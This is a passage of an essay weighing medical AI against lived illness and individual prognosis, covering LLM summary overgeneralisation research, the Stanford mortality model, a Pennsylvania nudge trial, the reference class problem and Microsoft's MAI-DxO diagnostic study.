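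Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, would limit opaque systems to patients in desperate situations and to cases where doctors can confirm the result, as a writer does with a spellchecker. A radiologist can confirm a mark that AI puts on a mammogram by looking at the spot. It is harder to confirm AI's decision about who gets a second reader, because the remaining radiologist can't know what a colleague would have noticed. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* also finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

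### Language models that overstate research

Chin-Yee has since studied reliability by experiment, with the philosopher Uwe Peters. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), they tested whether chatbots keep the limits on a study's conclusions when they summarise it. Doctors and medical students use chatbots for this, and a summary that leaves out which patients a trial covered could lead to the wrong treatment.

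They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals, and 600 were summaries of full articles, mostly on clinical studies. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- It described a whole category without a number or a word such as "many", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It used the present tense, so that "the drug reduced pain" became "the drug reduces pain".
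- It recommended an action, for example that doctors should offer a therapy, where the original only reported a result.

The odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors, and the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

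Asking for accuracy did not prevent generalised conclusions. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had such a conclusion. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries when the prompt only asked for a summary, and 80 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. Results varied widely between models, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. Making the output less random reduced the problem considerably in the models where the researchers could control that setting.

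The standard is strict, and many readers would take "reduced" and "reduces" to mean much the same in a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were true, and they accept that general statements are sometimes justified and useful. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get what the original said. That is reasonable, but the percentages don't measure how often the summaries contain dangerous medical errors.

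The models are also old now. Peters and Chin-Yee chose four of them in January 2024 and tested the other six in March 2025, so even the latest results were about 21 months old by December 2026. Newer models may well do better, but that needs testing too. In this study, Llama 3.3 did far worse than Llama 2, and ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, although the newer ChatGPT-4.5 closed most of that gap.

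## The third problem: lived illness and prediction for one patient

The third problem in Chin-Yee and Upshur's abstract concerns what numbers leave out of human experience. It would still apply to an algorithm that had passed every test of accuracy and whose output doctors could explain.

Two people with heart failure may have identical test results. One spends the day reading and hardly notices the illness, while the other was a keen gardener and can no longer dig. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, describes what such results leave out by distinguishing the physical body, which instruments measure, from the lived body, which is the body as the patient experiences it. The distinction comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience.

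In the briefing, Chin-Yee and Upshur make the more practical claim that big-data methods systematically leave out much of medicine's most informative material, because values and goals are hard to represent as inputs to a quantitative model. They say a doctor has to learn this material from the patient. Their example is a Stanford University program that predicts death.

### The Stanford model

In *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning*, Avati, Jung and colleagues (2017) wanted to find hospital patients who might benefit from palliative care, which aims at comfort and quality of life in serious illness. About 80% of Americans would like to spend their last days at home, but only 20% do. Doctors tend to overestimate how long patients will live, so they refer them late or not at all. Palliative care teams are also too small to read every chart.

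The need for palliative care is hard to define, so the team instead predicted whether a patient would die in 3 to 12 months. Less than three months leaves too little time to arrange care. Beyond a year, predictions become unreliable, and the team's limited time is better spent on more urgent cases.

They used the records of 221,284 patients, 15,713 of whom had died. For each patient, the network received counts of the diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and visits in the previous year, along with age, sex, race and ethnicity. There were 13,654 possible inputs, though the average patient had entries for only 74.

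Avati and colleagues tested the model on about 22,000 patients kept out of the training data. When one patient died and another didn't, the model gave the higher score to the one who died in 93% of cases (87% among patients admitted to hospital). At a strict threshold, 90% of the patients it flagged died, but it found only 34% of the deaths. That may be acceptable for a small team that can't see everyone.

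Palliative care staff then reviewed the charts of 50 patients above the threshold and judged that all 50 had been suitable for referral, including any who lived longer than a year. This partly supports using death as a stand-in for need. But the review covered only patients with high scores, so it can't show how many suitable patients the model missed. The staff also judged from charts rather than asking patients what they wanted.

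The team could partly explain a score by deleting each code from a patient's record in turn and seeing how far the predicted probability fell. For one patient, whose rectal cancer had spread to the liver, the model predicted a 91% risk of death, but the patient survived the year. Deleting the liver cancer lowered the predicted risk by 13 percentage points, and deleting the number of scan visits lowered it by 22. This could show a doctor what had raised the score, but not how the patient was living with the cancer.

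### A randomised trial of prompts

Chin-Yee and Upshur accept that a well-validated tool of this kind could be useful. A later trial at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether a similar tool changes care. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after 40 weeks for 20,506 cancer patients at nine clinics.

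An algorithm estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months and flagged anyone at 10% or more. Doctors received a weekly list of upcoming appointments with flagged patients and a text message on the morning of each one, unless they opted out. The aim was for doctors to hold a "serious illness conversation" about the patient's priorities and understanding of the illness. Doctors also received weekly emails comparing their record with their colleagues'. The clinics started the programme at different times, in random order, so that the researchers could compare care with and without it.

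| Outcome | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation recorded, appointments with flagged patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversation recorded, appointments with other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolment in a hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

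The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, and those in the last three were not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and periods, the odds of a conversation with a flagged patient were 2.6 times as high with the prompts.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the algorithm, because no clinic received the emails without the predictions. Conversations also became more common with patients the algorithm had not flagged, which suggests that the emails themselves had an effect. The evidence on cancer drugs is weaker than the evidence on conversations, because only 24 patients in the comparison group received drugs that late, and the reduction was not statistically significant among flagged patients alone.

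How the trial counted conversations matters most for the third problem. Manz and colleagues counted one if the doctor filed a particular type of note. They did not measure patients' mood, distress or quality of life, which they list as a limitation. The trial therefore shows that software can get doctors to record more conversations about what patients want, but not that patients felt better understood or got what they asked for.

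A later trial with 4,450 high-risk patients, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, found only a marginal improvement in recorded conversations when researchers prompted both doctors and patients. The trial used an active control, so an improvement was harder to show.

### Prediction and prognostication

In the briefing, Chin-Yee and Upshur use the Stanford model to separate prediction from prognostication, which people often confuse. Prediction estimates a measurable outcome within some margin of error. Prognostication means helping a patient understand the likely course of an illness in the context of their life. They take this broader idea from an article by John Thomas and colleagues, who trace it to Hippocrates. Prognostication doesn't always need a number and can deal with outcomes other than death, and the doctor has to return to it as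 the illness changes.

A woman with advanced cancer might want to know whether she will be well enough to travel to her daughter's wedding in the spring, and whether another round of chemotherapy would leave her too tired to enjoy it. A 60% risk of death within a year doesn't answer either question, even if the figure is accurate.

Chin-Yee and Upshur list questions that they think no algorithm will answer, such as when to raise the subject of prognosis, when to use numbers and how to convey uncertainty. The Pennsylvania trial is a partial counterexample. An algorithm chose the appointments at which doctors were prompted to raise the subject, and doctors raised it more often. But they could ignore the prompt, and they had to decide for themselves what to say.

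Part of the difficulty of recording patients' values and goals is practical, since a hospital could ask every patient what matters most to them and store the answers. The answers would go out of date as people got sicker and changed their minds, but blood test results go out of date too. The deeper claim is that no record captures the experience itself. That is true, but doctors' notes don't capture it either, and as Stier acknowledges, nobody has access to another person's experience from the inside. If doctors have an advantage, it must come from what they can do in the room, such as noticing a hesitation and asking again.

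### What a 70% risk means for one person

Another limit of risk figures is that they depend on which facts about patients are recorded. Suppose that 1,000 patients share the same diagnosis and age group, and that 700 of them die within a year. A model that gives each of them a 70% risk is correct. Now suppose someone records whether they can walk unaided. Of the 500 who can, 250 (50%) die, and of the 500 who can't, 450 (90%) die. Nobody's condition has changed, and 70% is still right for the whole group, but it no longer seems right for anyone in it.

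A third fact would split the groups again. Each patient belongs to many groups with different death rates, and it is unclear which rate is the patient's own. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates it with a man called Sam, whose risk of dying in the next 12 months depends on which of his characteristics go into the calculation.

Using every available fact doesn't solve the problem, because the groups become too small to estimate a rate precisely. A death rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points among 500 patients, but about 22 points among 20 patients. With enough facts, each patient is in a group of one. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) concludes that researchers can measure the average rate in a large group and reject a model that gets it wrong, but they can't measure one person's probability.

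Larger data sets reduce only some of the uncertainty in a prediction for one patient. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes 59,400 models that researchers trained to diagnose ovarian cancer and applied to the same 100 patients. The models differed in the size of their training samples, in how the researchers had built them, and in the populations and measurement procedures behind the data. Larger samples greatly reduced the uncertainty that comes from having too few patients, but the uncertainty from the other sources remained large. A doctor who sees only one model's output would usually have no sign of that remaining uncertainty.

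None of this is unique to AI. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) raised the same problem with conventional clinical tools, which could each be valid and still give very different risks for the same person. The problem also affects a doctor who tells a patient that most people in her position live about a year. A large network makes it hard to say who "people in her position" are. A simple score might compare her with women of her age at the same stage of cancer, but nobody can describe the comparison so briefly when there are 13,654 possible inputs.

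### Whether AI will give doctors more time

If understanding a patient takes conversation, AI might help by making time for it. The briefing cautiously mentions this hope and quotes the physician Abraham Verghese and colleagues, who compare AI to the automatic blood pressure machines that relieved doctors of a chore. The cardiologist Eric Topol goes further. He considers the return of trust and "the human touch" a greater opportunity than reducing errors or even curing cancer (quoted in Hatherley 2023, *Data over dialogue*).

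Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, doubt that AI will give doctors more time with patients. Somebody has to collect and check the data AI needs. Manufacturers worried about lawsuits might design their systems to flag anything possibly relevant, which would give doctors more to read. Even if AI did save time, hospitals could use that time to treat more patients, because demand for health care is almost unlimited and managers can count patients treated much more easily than they can measure care. Sparrow and Hatherley call the idea of AI rehumanising medicine "a commendable ambition rather than a reliable forecast", and think it would take good design and a campaign by doctors to achieve. In the later thesis, Hatherley argues that medical AI is more likely to damage relationships between doctors and patients than to improve them.

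The economic argument is more durable because it doesn't depend on how good the software is. It is still a prediction about institutions, and a hospital could choose differently. AI saved radiologists work in the Swedish breast screening trial, but that doesn't show how the saved time was used. In the Pennsylvania trial, even with prompts, doctors recorded no conversation at more than 86% of appointments with flagged patients, and Manz and colleagues suggest that lack of time may have limited the prompts' effect.

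### A warning and a demand for evidence

Stier, writing in November 2026, fears that medicine could lose sight of the individual patient while trying to personalise treatment. Stier proposes the name "homogenization bias" for a system's tendency to favour whatever suits the typical patient, and "personality neglect bias" for its failure to consider someone's values or ways of coping. Remote care could add to the problem, because a doctor watching a stream of readings may miss how a particular patient is coping. Stier doesn't condemn all remote care, and thinks that much less is lost in a video call between a doctor and patient who know each other well.

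Stier argues that leaving the final decision to a human doctor may not solve the problem, because doctors tend to trust computers, may be unable to correct a system they don't understand, and work under commercial pressure. Stier also argues that a system's success in a population doesn't prove it will work for a particular patient, and that this uncertainty becomes hazardous when nobody understands the algorithm. But a patient taking a well-understood drug for the first time also relies on results from other people. Nor does understanding an algorithm remove the uncertainty, since several well-understood models can disagree about the same person.

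Stier says the argument is a warning rather than a prediction and doesn't rest on empirical evidence. That is reasonable for a warning, but it leaves open how often any of this happens and whether it happens more with AI than in an ordinary rushed clinic.

Three months earlier, in *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) asked for this kind of evidence from a related group of critics, who worry that AI will cause epistemic injustice. This means wronging people as sources of knowledge, for example by dismissing a patient's account of her pain out of prejudice. Hummel replies that a doctor can give less weight to what a patient says without being unjust. If a well-tested program estimates addiction risk better than patients or doctors can, trusting it may be reasonable. Hummel therefore argues that critics should show that prejudice is at work, and look at how accurate the system is and whether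 care gets better or worse.

Hummel takes the critics seriously and discusses NarxCare, American software that scores the risks of prescribing opioid painkillers. When researchers checked one of its scores against a standard questionnaire, the patients whom the score wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Hummel concludes that this is a real injustice, because the software overrides people on something relevant that they know and it gets wrong.

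Hummel also distinguishes between defining a medical problem and solving it. Lived experience isn't needed for every problem, but sometimes it should change how people define one. This distinction is useful in the Stanford case. Predicting whether a patient will die within a year is a matter of accuracy, and the patient may have little to add to the model's answer. But the patient should be heard on whether survival is the outcome that matters most. Hummel admits that the demand for evidence can be unfair if researchers accept only familiar kinds. People with fibromyalgia, for instance, have persistent symptoms that standard tests don't detect.

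### Systems that work through conversation

Unlike the programs in the briefing, a system that can talk to patients could ask about the wedding. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced one such system, MAI-DxO, in October, on the day that *Science* published the study of it. Its several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the possible diagnoses.

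According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors, because the study left out the specialists and teams who would normally handle the most difficult cases. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), much of the system's improvement came from better underlying language models, and Microsoft's way of organising them added to it. If so, the results should keep improving as the models do.

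These results weaken one part of the case in the briefing. Chin-Yee and Upshur observe that doctors often discover new, relevant information by taking a patient's history themselves instead of relying on the file. MAI-DxO also asks its own questions, and it used the answers better than the generalists did. Patients can also state their goals in ordinary words, so a language model can take those goals into account without anyone first turning them into numbers on a form.

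The study is much weaker evidence about prognostication. The cases were simulated, so no one was frightened, changed their mind or had to live with the result. Each case also had a correct diagnosis, whereas the question of whether a woman should have more chemotherapy before her daughter's wedding has no predetermined answer. The simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To test the third problem, researchers there would need to check the diagnoses and also ask patients whether they understood what lay ahead and whether their treatment fitted what they wanted.
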